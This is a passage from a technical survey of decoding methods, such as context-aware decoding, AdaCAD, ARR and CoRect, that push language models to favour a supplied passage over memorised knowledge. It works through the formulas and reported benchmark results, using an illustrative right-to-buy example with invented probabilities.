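These studies concern code, queries and arithmetic, but both problems also affect a mask that permits only words from the passage. The first is that the prior can still influence the choice. In the New Zealand example, the model chose New Zealand over France because it gave a high probability to New York, which the passage never mentions. *How Optimal is Greedy Decoding for Extractive Question Answering?* (2021) describes an algorithm, exact-extract, that avoids this for short answers. It computes the probability of every possible span of the passage and returns the most probable one, which in the example would be France. A passage of n tokens has about n² spans, but many share their opening tokens, so n runs of the decoder are enough.

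The second problem is that the correct answer may not be in the passage. The text about Argentina's World Cup wins gives the years but not the total, so a mask built from it could rule out "three". Restricting the answer to the passage therefore works only for questions whose answers appear there word for word.

### Adding a fixed bias

A *logit bias* makes chosen tokens more likely without forbidding the rest. It adds a constant δ to the logit of each chosen token before softmax, which multiplies that token's odds against any token outside the set by e^δ. A bias of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20. If the model gives 1979 a probability of 0.50 and 1980 a probability of 0.40, a bias of just over 0.22 on 1980 reverses their order. As δ grows without limit, the probability of every token outside the set approaches zero, which is the effect of a mask.

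*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) applies this idea to context-following. Its simplest version gives the same δ to every token that occurs in the source text, regardless of which tokens matter, a limitation noted in the paper. For example, a passage on the right to buy might well mention that Thatcher took office in 1979. Both years would then receive the bonus, leaving the odds between them unchanged, while "council" and "the" would also become more likely. The paper also presents versions that vary the bonus by input and by token.

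Other methods use the model's internal states to set the size of the bonus, but they alter only the output. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) raises the probabilities of context tokens according to how much attention they receive. *CoCoLex* (2025), a method for legal text, compares the current hidden state with the stored hidden states of the context's tokens. It turns the similarities into a second distribution, which favours copying, and mixes this with the model's own.

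The right size for the bias depends on how close the competing tokens' logits are. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied models that had to reproduce contract clauses, code and random keys exactly. The models erred either by replacing a token in the middle of the passage or by continuing past its end. The researchers measured the gap between the logit of the next source token and the highest logit among the other tokens. This gap was usually large for correctly copied tokens, while the errors clustered where it was near zero.

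CopyGen applies only a small correction. Once the recent output matches a stretch of the source, it proposes further tokens to copy. It then checks them one by one, adding a learned positive or negative bias, and stops at the first token that falls below a threshold. This raised exact match by about 35% in relative terms, averaged over three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks involved no conflict with the models' memory. Where a model firmly remembers a different answer, the source token may score much further below the model's preferred token, and a small correction may not be enough.

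Too large a bias can also reduce accuracy. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed bias to control the reading level of text from Llama 3.1 8B, applying it only to tokens already among the model's 100 most likely. A bias of 1.0 gave the intended level 65% of the time and a bias of 1.5 gave it 85% of the time, but accuracy fell at 2.0 and 2.5 as the model began to produce typical words that did not fit.

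### Contrastive decoding

A fixed bias requires a list of tokens chosen in advance. *Contrastive decoding* instead calculates a separate bias for every token by comparing two sets of predictions. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) compared a large model with a small one, such as OPT-13B with OPT-125M. It favoured tokens to which the large model gave a much higher probability than the small one did, on the reasoning that small models are more prone to repetition and incoherence.

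*Context-aware decoding* (CAD), the method of Shi and colleagues, uses the same model twice, once with the passage and once without it. Write p_ctx(t) for the probability of token t with the passage and p_pri(t) for its probability without. The ratio p_ctx(t) / p_pri(t) measures how much the passage has raised the token, and its logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information* between the token and the passage. CAD multiplies the ordinary probability by this ratio, raised to a power α that sets the strength:

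p_new(t) ∝ p_ctx(t) · (p_ctx(t) / p_pri(t))^α = p_ctx(t)^(1+α) · p_pri(t)^(−α).

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be divided by their sum. Because softmax divides by the same sum for every token, taking logarithms gives an equivalent rule for the logits:

z_new(t) = (1+α) · z_ctx(t) − α · z_pri(t) = z_ctx(t) + α · (z_ctx(t) − z_pri(t)).

The last form shows that CAD adds a bias to each token's logit, equal to α times the change that the passage made to that logit. With α = 0, CAD is ordinary decoding. If the probabilities are the same with and without the passage, CAD has no effect, whatever the value of α.

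### The right-to-buy example in numbers

Suppose that without the passage the model gives 1979 a probability of 0.80, 1980 a probability of 0.10, and all other tokens together 0.10. With the passage, the figures are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The passage has had a large effect, but 1979 still comes first. At α = 1 the rule is to square the probability with the passage and divide by the probability without it:

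- 1979: 0.50² / 0.80 = 0.3125
- 1980: 0.40² / 0.10 = 1.6
- other tokens: 0.10² / 0.10 = 0.10

The sum is 2.0125, and dividing by it gives the last column below.

| Token | Without the passage | With the passage (α = 0) | CAD, α = 0.5 | CAD, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 1980 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Other tokens | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Columns may not add up to 1 because of rounding, and the calculation assumes that the passage doesn't change the probabilities of the other tokens. The passage multiplied the odds of 1980 against 1979 by 6.4, and CAD multiplies them by a further 6.4^α. In this example, 1980 becomes more likely than 1979 once α exceeds about 0.12.

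The same arithmetic gives a high weight to any token whose probability rises steeply, whether or not it makes sense as an answer. Suppose the probability of another token, such as an unrelated word from the passage, rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its weight at α = 1 is 0.01² / 0.0001 = 1.0, compared with 1.6 for 1980. Random sampling would produce this token once in a hundred times before the correction and about once in three after it. Greedy decoding would still choose 1980 at α = 1, but it would choose the unrelated token once α exceeds about 1.15.

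Li, Holtzman and colleagues had found a real case of this. In a biographical text, the nonsense token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one, which gave it the highest contrast of any token. They added a *plausibility constraint*, which discards every token whose probability under the large model is less than a tenth of the top token's. If the run with the passage took the place of the large model in the right-to-buy example, the cut-off would be 0.05, which would remove the stray token and keep both years.

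CAD's formula has no such filter. The filter matters less for CAD than for the original method, because CAD also multiplies by p_ctx(t), which keeps the weights of extremely rare tokens low. With the same two probabilities, "NetMessage" would have a weight of about 0.0001 under CAD at α = 1. The risk comes from moderately unlikely tokens, like the one that rose to 0.01. *PromptCD* (2026), a method that contrasts two prompts, describes the same risk and uses the same filter.

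### The original results

In 2023, Shi and colleagues tested CAD on eight models that are now several generations old. They set α to 1 for knowledge conflicts and 0.5 for summaries. They used NQ-Swap, the unaltered Natural Questions, and MemoTrap, in which the model is instructed to end a well-known proverb with an unusual word, such as finishing "Better late than" with "early". In MemoTrap, the instruction takes the place of the passage. The table gives exact match without and with CAD for four of the eight models.

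| Model | NQ-Swap | Natural Questions, unaltered | MemoTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 18.8 → 36.9 | 29.2 → 32.2 | 32.5 → 44.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 11.7 → 36.7 | 22.3 → 33.6 | 23.8 → 57.1 |
| LLaMA-30B | 9.6 → 37.7 | 23.8 → 34.0 | 25.8 → 50.6 |
| FLAN-T5, 11B | 73.0 → 77.1 | 85.5 → 82.5 | 82.0 → 88.7 |

CAD nearly quadrupled LLaMA-30B's score on NQ-Swap, but the model still got more than 60% of the answers wrong. Larger OPT models gained more than smaller ones on the two conflict tests, which fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that larger models relied more on memory. FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model, already scored well without CAD and gained little. It lost up to 3 points on the unaltered questions, which Shi and colleagues attribute to its training on that dataset.

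The middle column complicates the explanation, because LLaMA-30B also gained 10 points on questions where the passage was true and a correct memory would have agreed with it. Weakening a wrong prior can explain some of that gain, since the model's memory was often wrong or out of date. But CAD also raises the score of every token that the passage makes more likely, so some of the gain, here and on NQ-Swap, probably comes from better extraction of answers. CAD also improved summaries, where there is often no remembered answer to overcome. On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, it raised LLaMA-30B's score on a measure of factual consistency from 76.8 to 87.8.

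Later researchers found that a single α for every question does harm where memory and passage agree, and developed versions that adjust it.

### What the correction leaves in place

Masks, biases and contrasts, like forcing, do not change the hidden states behind the current prediction at any layer. In the example, CAD at α = 1 outputs 1980, but the run with the passage still produces a state that favours 1979 by 5 to 4. Ma and colleagues object to output-level methods mainly because, they say, these methods do nothing to stop the intermediate layers from drifting towards the remembered answer.

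Özgü and colleagues point out that the goal of a format constraint is to keep the model's own distribution but limit it to valid outputs, and that multiplying each token's probability by the right factor achieves this exactly. Making a model follow its context is different because the model's own distribution needs correcting. Even so, for a single next token, changing the output can produce any probabilities that editing hidden states could. The two approaches can differ only in which probabilities practical methods produce and in what the model writes afterwards.

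The correction affects later steps only through the emitted token. Once "1980" is in the text, every later position can attend to it as to any other token, but those positions can also attend to the hidden states from earlier positions, which the method has not changed. A model made to write "1980" might therefore continue with "the year Margaret Thatcher took office", which is true of 1979, the answer it would have given without the correction.

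CAD adds each emitted token to both runs, the one with the passage and the one without it. If the model writes years digit by digit and CAD has just selected the "8" of 1980, both runs continue from "198". Neither can still produce the remembered 1979, and the correction at the last digit depends on what the model would write after "198" with and without the passage.

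## When does output-level correction go too far?

CAD applies the same rule to every token, whether or not the model needs correcting. Setting α = 1 fixes the right-to-buy answer, but it can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues put CAD and its main successors into one formula, which can be used to calculate when each of these happens.

### One formula for several methods

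The formula mixes the model's probabilities without the passage, p_pri, and with it, p_ctx:

q(t) ∝ p_pri(t)^(1−τ) · p_ctx(t)^τ.

Jiang and colleagues call this a *power family*. At τ = 0 the model answers from memory alone, and at τ = 1 it decodes normally with the passage in the prompt. Values between 0 and 1 are called *interpolation*, and values above 1 *extrapolation*. In extrapolation the exponent on p_pri is negative, so the more likely a token is from memory, the more weight it loses. CAD is the case τ = 1 + α, so α = 1 means τ = 2.

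To compare two tokens a and b, let L_pri be the logarithm of p_pri(a) / p_pri(b), and L_ctx the same for p_ctx. The normalising sum cancels, which leaves a straight line in τ:

L(τ) = (1−τ) · L_pri + τ · L_ctx.

Interpolation therefore keeps the odds between the two tokens somewhere between their odds in the two runs, while extrapolation can push them arbitrarily far. The tokens swap order where L(τ) = 0, at the *reversal threshold*

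τ* = L_pri / (L_pri − L_ctx).

In the right-to-buy example, with 1980 as token a, L_pri is ln(0.10/0.80) = −2.08 and L_ctx is ln(0.40/0.50) = −0.22. The threshold is 2.08/1.86, or about 1.12, which matches the earlier result that CAD needs an α of about 0.12.

The same arithmetic can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose that without a passage, another model gives the correct answer, 1980, a probability of 0.90 and 1979 only 0.02. Adding a passage that gives 1980 as the start of the scheme but also mentions Thatcher's election in 1979 changes these probabilities to 0.60 and 0.20. 1980 is still the more likely answer, but the passage has raised the probability of 1979 tenfold, so CAD switches to 1979 once 1 + α exceeds about 1.41. At α = 1, CAD gives 1979 five times the weight of 1980.

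### Is extrapolation ever needed?

Jiang and colleagues distinguish three cases. In a *correction* case the prior is wrong and the context is right, in a *resistance* case the prior is right and the context is wrong, and in an *agreement* case both are right. They argue that no fixed τ suits both correction and resistance. In both, the model switches from the prior's answer to the context's at some τ between 0 and 1. That switch fixes the answer in a correction case but makes it wrong in a resistance case, where raising τ above 1 only strengthens the wrong answer.

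The argument about correction assumes that L_ctx is positive when a is the right answer, which means that the model already prefers that answer once it has the passage. Ordinary decoding would then get the token right without CAD. Shi and colleagues designed CAD for cases where the passage makes the right answer more likely but the model still prefers a wrong one, as when LLaMA miscounted Argentina's World Cup titles. In such cases L_ctx is negative and the threshold is above 1, as it is for 1980, so interpolation can't correct the answer.

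The theory therefore doesn't show that extrapolation is unnecessary. In designing their own method, Jiang and colleagues say that correction needs it. How often it is needed depends on how often a model ranks the remembered answer above the right one even when the right one is in its context.

### What CAD does in the three cases

To measure the three situations separately, Jiang and colleagues built *TriState-Bench*. They drew people, places and scientific terms from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. For each one, they had a language model write a correct passage, an incorrect passage and three versions of a question. They then asked each model under test all three versions without a passage to check what it could answer from memory, which NQ-Swap does not do. A fact counted as known if the model answered all three correctly and as unknown if it missed all three, and they dropped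 facts with mixed results. Correction cases pair an unknown fact with the correct passage, resistance cases pair a known fact with the incorrect passage, and agreement cases pair a known fact with the correct passage.

The table gives exact-match scores for ordinary decoding and for CAD at α = 1, with 400 questions per cell. The models are base versions, without instruction tuning.

| Model | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
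|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59.50 → 21.75 | 4.50 → 0.75 | 64.75 → 21.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.25 → 70.50 | 5.25 → 0.25 | 82.75 → 25.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.50 → 25.75 | 1.00 → 0.25 | 86.00 → 36.25 |
| Llama2-13B | 86.50 → 66.00 | 1.75 → 0.50 | 93.75 → 72.50 |

CAD lowered every score, including those for correction, the task Shi and colleagues designed it for. One reason is that the benchmark contains few cases that need it. Three of the four models already gave the passage's answer to 86–91% of the correction questions. Llama3-8B did so less often, but its errors don't seem to come from relying on memory over the passage. Its correction score rose from 59.50 to 70.50 when Jiang and colleagues lowered τ from 1 to 0.75, which moves the model towards its memory. If the model had been answering from memory instead of the passage, the score should have fallen.

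CAD is less responsible for the low scores in the resistance column than it might seem. Without a passage, the four models answered between 72% and 94% of these questions correctly. Adding the false passage cut that to about 5% or less under ordinary decoding, so CAD could lower accuracy only slightly further.

The value of α also matters. Shi and colleagues found that α = 0.5 generally worked well, even on conflicts. At α = 0.25, Mistral-7B and Llama2-13B lost at most 2 points on correction and agreement, but Llama3-8B still lost 15 points on correction and 23 on agreement. Ma and colleagues also report much better scores for CAD on other datasets.

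### Running on, stopping early and breaking down

In most correction and agreement cases, the model already gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one when it has the passage. Many of CAD's losses in these cases come from its effect on the rest of the output. The same formula accounts for these losses if one of the two tokens is the stop token.

Suppose the model has just written "1980" and must now either stop or add a comma and continue. Without the passage, it gives stopping a probability of 0.80 and the comma 0.10. With the passage, where the date occurs mid-sentence, the figures are 0.60 and 0.30. Ordinary decoding stops. CAD at α = 1 gives stopping a weight of 0.60²/0.80 = 0.45 and the comma 0.30²/0.10 = 0.90, so the model carries on. (These numbers are invented too.)

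Llama3-8B mostly failed by copying long stretches of the passage instead of answering briefly. When asked which country has the most pyramids, it answered "Sudan" at τ = 0.75, but at τ = 2 it copied a whole sentence about Sudan's 200 to 255 known pyramids. That is a worse answer to a short question, and exact match counts it as wrong, but it still contains the correct fact. The fall in exact match from 64.75 to 21.25 therefore overstates how often CAD made the model get the content wrong.

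Qwen2.5-7B tended to stop too soon, turning "Greenland shark" into "Greenland" and "Alexander Fleming" into "Alexander". Jiang and colleagues' formula implies that this happens when the passage has made stopping more likely, relative to continuing, than it was when the model answered from memory. They instead attribute it to a strong prior preference for stopping, which they say the negative exponent amplifies, but a negative exponent penalises whatever the prior favours.

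Mistral-7B broke down altogether, producing strings of underscores, bare headings such as "Instructions:" and a copyright notice from a homework website. Tokens like these have tiny probabilities in both runs, but dividing by a tiny p_pri can give them a large weight. The same problem with a nonsense token led Li, Holtzman and colleagues to add their plausibility constraint.

### Letting the conflict set the strength

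A passage shifts many probabilities whether or not it conflicts with the model's memory, so CAD intervenes even when the two agree. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) measured this with Llama3-70B in *AdaCAD*. They asked the model 500 questions from Natural Questions and wrote its answers into the passages, so that the passages agreed with its memory. On this set, called NQ-Synth, CAD reordered the 20 most likely tokens about as much as on NQ-Swap, where passages and memory conflict. The rank correlation between the order before and after the correction was 0.57 on NQ-Synth and 0.56 on NQ-Swap.

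AdaCAD replaces the fixed α with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between p_pri and p_ctx, recalculated for each token. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. The highest divergence in each answer averaged 0.45 on NQ-Swap and 0.28 on NQ-Synth, so AdaCAD corrects less when there is no conflict. The table gives accuracy for Llama3-70B.

| Method | NQ-Swap (conflict) | NQ-Synth (no conflict) |
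|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 51.6 | 88.2 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 79.6 | 64.0 |
| COIECD | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 |

AdaCAD avoided most of CAD's harm but also lost more than half of CAD's benefit. On five other datasets, where the passages were not deliberately altered, Llama3-8B averaged 62.9 with ordinary decoding, 62.6 with AdaCAD, and 59.2 with a version of CAD whose α Wang and colleagues had tuned for each dataset. For that model, AdaCAD's advantage over ordinary decoding therefore came entirely from NQ-Swap.

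*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang et al., 2024) introduces COIECD, the third method in the table. COIECD classifies tokens as conflicting or non-conflicting. At its usual setting of α = 1, it applies CAD's full correction to conflicting tokens and none to the others. To classify the tokens, it subtracts the entropy of p_pri (the average surprisal without the passage) from each token's surprisal given the passage, −ln p_ctx(t), and applies softmax. Tokens whose result falls outside a certain band count as conflicting.

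As published, this test doesn't depend on the prior, because the entropy is the same for every token and adding a constant doesn't change a softmax. With the published settings, the rule flags the leading tokens only if at least two of them have more than a quarter of the top token's probability in the run with the passage, so it detects uncertainty among the top tokens. In the right-to-buy example, 0.50 and 0.40 meet this condition, so both years receive the full correction and 1980 becomes the top token. If the model had given 1979 a probability of 0.85 and 1980 only 0.10, COIECD would not have corrected the error. This may be why it gained nothing on NQ-Swap in the table. COIECD can still be the safer choice where CAD reduces accuracy. On Natural Questions, Yuan and colleagues found that CAD lowered exact match for the 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 from 46.0 to 38.9, while COIECD raised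 it to 48.8.

In *CoCoA*, Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025) set τ at each step using three signals: a different divergence measure (Rényi), how much the passage reduces the model's uncertainty, and how far the top token leads the second with the passage included. They report the best results in this group, averaging 71.7 over six question-answering datasets with Llama3-8B, compared with 60.4 for ordinary decoding and 62.5 for AdaCAD.

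It is hard to tell what produced those results. The CoCoA paper describes a weight on the context that rises with the conflict, but in its printed formula the weight falls as the conflict grows. The formula also stays within the interpolation range. Jiang and colleagues found that the public code matches neither the description nor the formula. It fixes the weight at 0.5 and adds a CAD-like term, which makes τ = 1.5 at every step, the same as CAD with α = 0.5. In their tests the two gave identical scores for Llama2-13B, as expected. For Mistral-7B, however, CoCoA scored 55.50 on correction and CAD scored 87.00, a difference that this equivalence doesn't explain. Both their poor results for CoCoA and the good results in the original paper are therefore weak evidence about the method as described.

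### Moving back towards memory

AdaCAD and CAD can only push the model further towards the passage than ordinary decoding does. Jiang and colleagues' method, *Adaptive Regime Routing* (ARR), can also pull it back. At each step, ARR compares the highest probability in p_ctx with the highest in p_pri. If the model is more confident with the passage, ARR extrapolates by setting τ = 1 + s, where s is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the model is more confident without the passage, ARR interpolates by setting τ = 1 − s.

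ARR raised exact match on the resistance cases to 33.25 for Llama3-8B, 22.50 for Mistral-7B, 17.00 for Llama2-13B and 15.75 for Qwen2.5-7B. No other method that used the passage exceeded 5.25 on these cases at its standard setting. Correction scores fell by between 2 and 4 points for three of the models, while Llama3-8B improved on all three kinds of case. Even with ARR, the models still missed most of the right answers that the false passages had displaced.

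ARR's results were more mixed elsewhere. On Natural Questions, where the passages are reliable, ARR lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 60.35 to 48.38 but raised Llama3-8B's from 31.61 to 36.37. With ARR, the instruction-tuned Llama2-13B gained 10.5 points on resistance but lost 17.8 on correction, and its overall TriState-Bench score fell from 50.17 to 44.17. TriState-Bench has equal numbers of resistance and correction cases. A system that retrieves mostly accurate documents would retrieve far fewer false passages, so ARR's gains on those passages would matter less.

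The right-to-buy example shows where the method is weak. The next table applies each rule to the example's invented probabilities.

| Method | τ | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 1 | 1979 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 2 | 1980 |
| AdaCAD | 1.09 | 1979, very narrowly |
| COIECD, α = 1 | 2 for both years | 1980 |
| CoCoA, printed formula | almost 0 | 1979 |
| CoCoA, public code | 1.5 | 1980 |
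| ARR | 0.91 | 1979 |

AdaCAD moves in the right direction but stops just short of the threshold at 1.12, while ARR moves in the wrong direction. The model gave 1979 a probability of 0.80 from memory. With the passage, it was split between two years, and its top probability fell to 0.50. ARR treats this drop as a sign that the passage is unreliable, but a correct passage will often cause the same drop when the model's memory strongly favors a different answer.

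### Whether the context deserves trust

No rule based only on p_pri and p_ctx can always determine whether the model should follow the passage or its memory. Two questions can produce exactly the same pair of distributions even though the passage corrects an outdated memory in one and falsely contradicts a correct memory in the other. The rule would handle both questions the same way, so it would get one of them wrong.

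Confidence still helps on average, since models tend to be more confident when they are correct, but TriState-Bench probably makes it look more useful than it is. Its correction cases are facts that the model got wrong in all three wordings. Many of these will be facts it never learned, so without context it spreads probability over many answers. Outdated facts that the model still holds with high confidence are the harder and more important case. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their gate ignores source reliability and whether the evidence is consistent.

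A passage can also do harm without stating anything false. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, call it *neutral regression* when a model abandons a correct answer because of a passage that gives it no good reason to. In one example, the model was asked when the United States normalised relations with China. Without the passage, it correctly answered January 1, 1979. The passage mentioned only a major announcement in 1978, but with it the model switched to 1978 under ordinary decoding, CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA.

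The proposed remedy, NWCAD, runs the model with and without the passage and mostly picks one of the two predictions instead of blending them. If the two distributions are similar and the model is confident without the passage, NWCAD copies the memory-only prediction. Otherwise it uses the ordinary prediction with the passage, unless that prediction is uncertain, in which case it falls back on a contrastive method. The fallback handled 1% to 2% of tokens, and removing it made almost no difference on samples of 100 questions with Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that choosing the right source matters more than amplifying the difference between the two.

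Choosing between memory and the passage is still difficult. In one of those samples, whose passages contained misleading details, the model scored 50% without the passage, 29% with it and 31% with NWCAD. The "no worse" in the name also means no worse than the model's answer from memory, so the method preserves wrong memories as well as right ones. In the right-to-buy example, the two distributions are similar enough, and the model's confidence without the passage is high enough, for NWCAD to discard the passage and answer 1979.

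Sometimes the user, rather than the model, should decide which source to follow. A lawyer asking what a contract provides wants the answer from the contract, even if it is unusual, while someone checking a rumour does not want the model to just repeat it. Shi and colleagues had the first situation in mind, and describe CAD as overriding the prior with "reliable and trusted information".

Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, build this choice into the decoding. Their method, *Intent-Guided Decoding*, has two modes. In STRICT mode the user's prompt tells the model to answer from the context, and in TRUTH mode it warns that the context may be misleading and asks for the factually correct answer. At each step the method runs the model on the original prompt, on a prompt that demands the context's answer, and on several prompts that ask for an answer from memory. It then combines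 them:

p_new(t) ∝ p_user(t) · (p_ctx(t) / p_mem(t))^λ.

A positive λ favours the context and a negative one favours memory. The method leaves λ at zero unless the context and memory runs clearly disagree. When they do, its sign depends on the runs' confidence scores and on a preset trust in the context, which is 0.9 in STRICT mode and 0.3 in TRUTH mode. With these values, the method favours memory in STRICT mode only if memory's score is more than nine times the context's, and favours the context in TRUTH mode only if the context's score is more than 2.3 times memory's. The method also scales λ down if the passage gives little support to the context's answer or if the memory prompts produce inconsistent answers.

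Jin, Yang and Chen tested five models on six datasets of 500 questions each. On the three datasets with deliberately false passages, the method scored up to 65.4 points higher than ordinary decoding with the same prompts at recovering the true answer, and it preserved or improved context-following in STRICT mode. TRUTH mode has an advantage on these datasets because it favours the model's memory over the passage. In ordinary use, though, a person who asks for the truth about something that changed after the model's training needs the passage, and TRUTH mode still favours memory.

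The user's intent determines which source should count, but the method still has to estimate from probabilities whether a passage is true, and that estimate can override the user. Before any of these steps, a filter returns the memory answer if the memory prompts consistently produce it and favour it by at least three to one, and the original prompt doesn't favour the context's answer. The filter's published conditions are the same in both modes. If the STRICT instruction left the right-to-buy probabilities unchanged, memory would favour 1979 by eight to one and the full prompt would favour it slightly, so the filter would return 1979 even though the user had asked for the passage's answer.

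## How does an edit to hidden states weaken the prior?

Unlike the methods described so far, CoRect, which Ma and colleagues published in February 2026, edits the model's hidden states. They designed it around their finding that the correct answer often ranks first in the later layers and then loses that rank, which they attribute to feed-forward layers pushing it down. CoRect first picks a token that the context seems to support, then cancels whatever the feed-forward layers do to lower that token's logit.

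A program could also just print the token chosen in the first stage, as the direct decoding method described earlier does. Forcing and internal editing can therefore start from the same choice. CoRect assumes that the model should follow the passage and does not check whether the passage is true.

### Choosing a target

At each step CoRect uses the logit lens to read the last k layers of two runs, one with the full prompt and one with only the instruction. It compares the log-probabilities of each token t:

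d(l, t) = log p_full(l, t) − log p_inst(l, t),

where p_full(l, t) and p_inst(l, t) are the probabilities read at layer l in the two runs. CoRect combines these differences over the k layers into a single score, D(t), and keeps the highest-scoring tokens as candidates. It then ranks the candidates by

score(t) = D(t) + λ · A(t).

A(t) measures how strongly the final layer attends to the places in the context where t occurs, and λ sets its weight. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the target.

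Subtracting the second run guards against choosing a token that the model would give a high probability anyway, such as the remembered answer or a common word. In the earlier right-to-buy example, the difference is 1.39 for 1980 and −0.47 for 1979, so 1980 scores higher even though the model would print 1979.

Using several layers helps in case the last layer demotes the right answer. Going too far back adds noise, because the lens is less reliable in earlier layers. Ma and colleagues tried values of k from 1 to 25. The best value was 10 on Natural Questions and 5 on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.

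The attention score guards against tokens that the passage makes more likely but doesn't support as answers. A passage on housing policy might raise the probability of many related words, but the model may attend mostly to the sentence with the date. More weight on attention improved results on Natural Questions. On XSum a moderate weight worked best, probably because a good summary often uses words that the article doesn't. Ma and colleagues set λ to 1 for standard question answering, 0.8 for questions that need more reasoning and 0.5 for summaries.

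D(t), the difference in log-probabilities, has no factor that holds back very unlikely tokens, a weakness that CAD partly avoids. The unrelated word from the earlier example became a hundred times more likely with the passage. Its difference is 4.6, more than three times that of "1980", and the attention score would have to make up the gap. In one of Ma and colleagues' own examples, the question was who performed at the Super Bowl 51 halftime show, and forcing the chosen tokens produced "liba Gaga". A passage about Lady Gaga seems unlikely to support "liba", so this weakness may explain the error.

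CoRect also chooses a target at every step, including steps where memory and context don't conflict. In *FIDES*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue that the conflict is concentrated in the few tokens that carry the answer, and that words like "the" should be decoded normally. Their method is a version of CAD that recalculates α for each token. It uses the differences in output probabilities and hidden states with and without the passage, and how much the prediction changes between the middle and last layers. Tokens that carried the answer received 3.3 times as much weight as others. Since the weights come from the method's own measure of conflict, this is only indirect evidence of where the conflict lies. But if Yu and colleagues are right, many of CoRect's targets are unnecessary, and how much harm they do depends on the second stage.

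### Cancelling the push against it

Let w be the target's unembedding vector and u the output of a feed-forward layer at the position where the next token is about to appear. The inner product u·w is the layer's direct contribution to the target's logit. If it is zero or positive, CoRect leaves the layer alone. If it is negative, CoRect adds a correction to the layer's output:

δ = −α · (u·w / ‖w‖²) · w,

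where ‖w‖ is the length of w. This correction, which Ma and colleagues call *rectification*, acts only on the part of u that points directly away from the target. The new contribution to the target's logit is

(u + δ)·w = (1 − α) · (u·w).

Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the edit works. Let w = (2, 0) and u = (−1, 3). Then u·w = −2 and ‖w‖² = 4, so the correction is α times (1, 0).

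| α | Correction δ | Edited output u + δ | Contribution to the target's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | (0, 0) | (−1, 3) | −2 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 3) | −1 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (1, 3) | +2 |

When α is between 0 and 1, the edit makes the layer lower the target's logit by less. At α = 1, the layer has no direct effect on the logit. Above 1, a layer that lowered the logit now raises it. Ma and colleagues use α = 1 throughout, and it also gave the best accuracy when they varied α on Natural Questions.

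The second number in u stays at 3 for any α. The edit doesn't change anything the layer writes in directions perpendicular to w, which might include information about grammar or the rest of the sentence.

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for moving along w. If J(l) is the matrix that describes how the final hidden state responds to a small change at layer l, the target's logit changes by approximately

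Δz ≈ Σ w·(J(l) δ(l)),

where the sum runs over the edited layers. They assume that J(l) is close to the identity matrix, so that a change made at one layer arrives at the end intact. The change in the logit is then just the sum of w·δ(l), and for a correction of a given length this is largest when the correction points along w.

The CoRect paper bases that assumption on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the residual stream as a communication channel that layers read from and add to. *A Mathematical Framework* mainly analyses models with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers. It also reports hints that some components erase old information by writing its negative, and later layers could do the same to CoRect's correction. The assumption is safest at the last layer, which is followed only by normalisation and unembedding,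 and less safe at earlier layers.

The method is slower than ordinary decoding because each token requires several passes through the model. Ma and colleagues suggest reusing stored computations from the prompt to reduce the delay.

### Why "disinhibition"?

Ma and colleagues call the edit at α = 1 disinhibition because it removes suppression of the target without adding support. Under their approximation, the target's logit can rise only by as much as the feed-forward layers had lowered it. In the earlier invented example, cancelling a contribution of −2 put 1980 ahead of 1979. If the passage had supported 1980 so weakly that its logit was 1 instead of 5, the same edit would raise it only to 3. The model would then still print 1979, whose logit is 6, whereas forcing would print 1980 in both cases.

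However, the correction is still a vector pointing towards the target, as an injected signal would be. Disinhibition differs in the size of the correction, which exactly offsets the layer's negative contribution. The distinction therefore depends on whether a contribution of zero is neutral.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose someone added the vector (0, 1) to every token's unembedding vector in the two-dimensional example. Every logit would change by the same amount, so the model's probabilities would stay the same. But w would become (2, 1), and u·w would change from −2 to +1. CoRect would therefore edit the layer in the original model but not in the modified one.

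One remedy is to first subtract the average unembedding vector from every unembedding vector, as *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) does. A layer's contribution is then zero when it changes the target's logit by the same amount as the average token's logit.

Even a negative contribution measured this way may not come from memory. Lad and colleagues studied GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on ordinary text, without planted conflicts. Near the end of the models, they found more neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens than raise it. They suggest that the last layers sharpen the prediction by removing features that are no longer useful. If so, CoRect would find layers to correct in almost any text, and would sometimes undo this sharpening.

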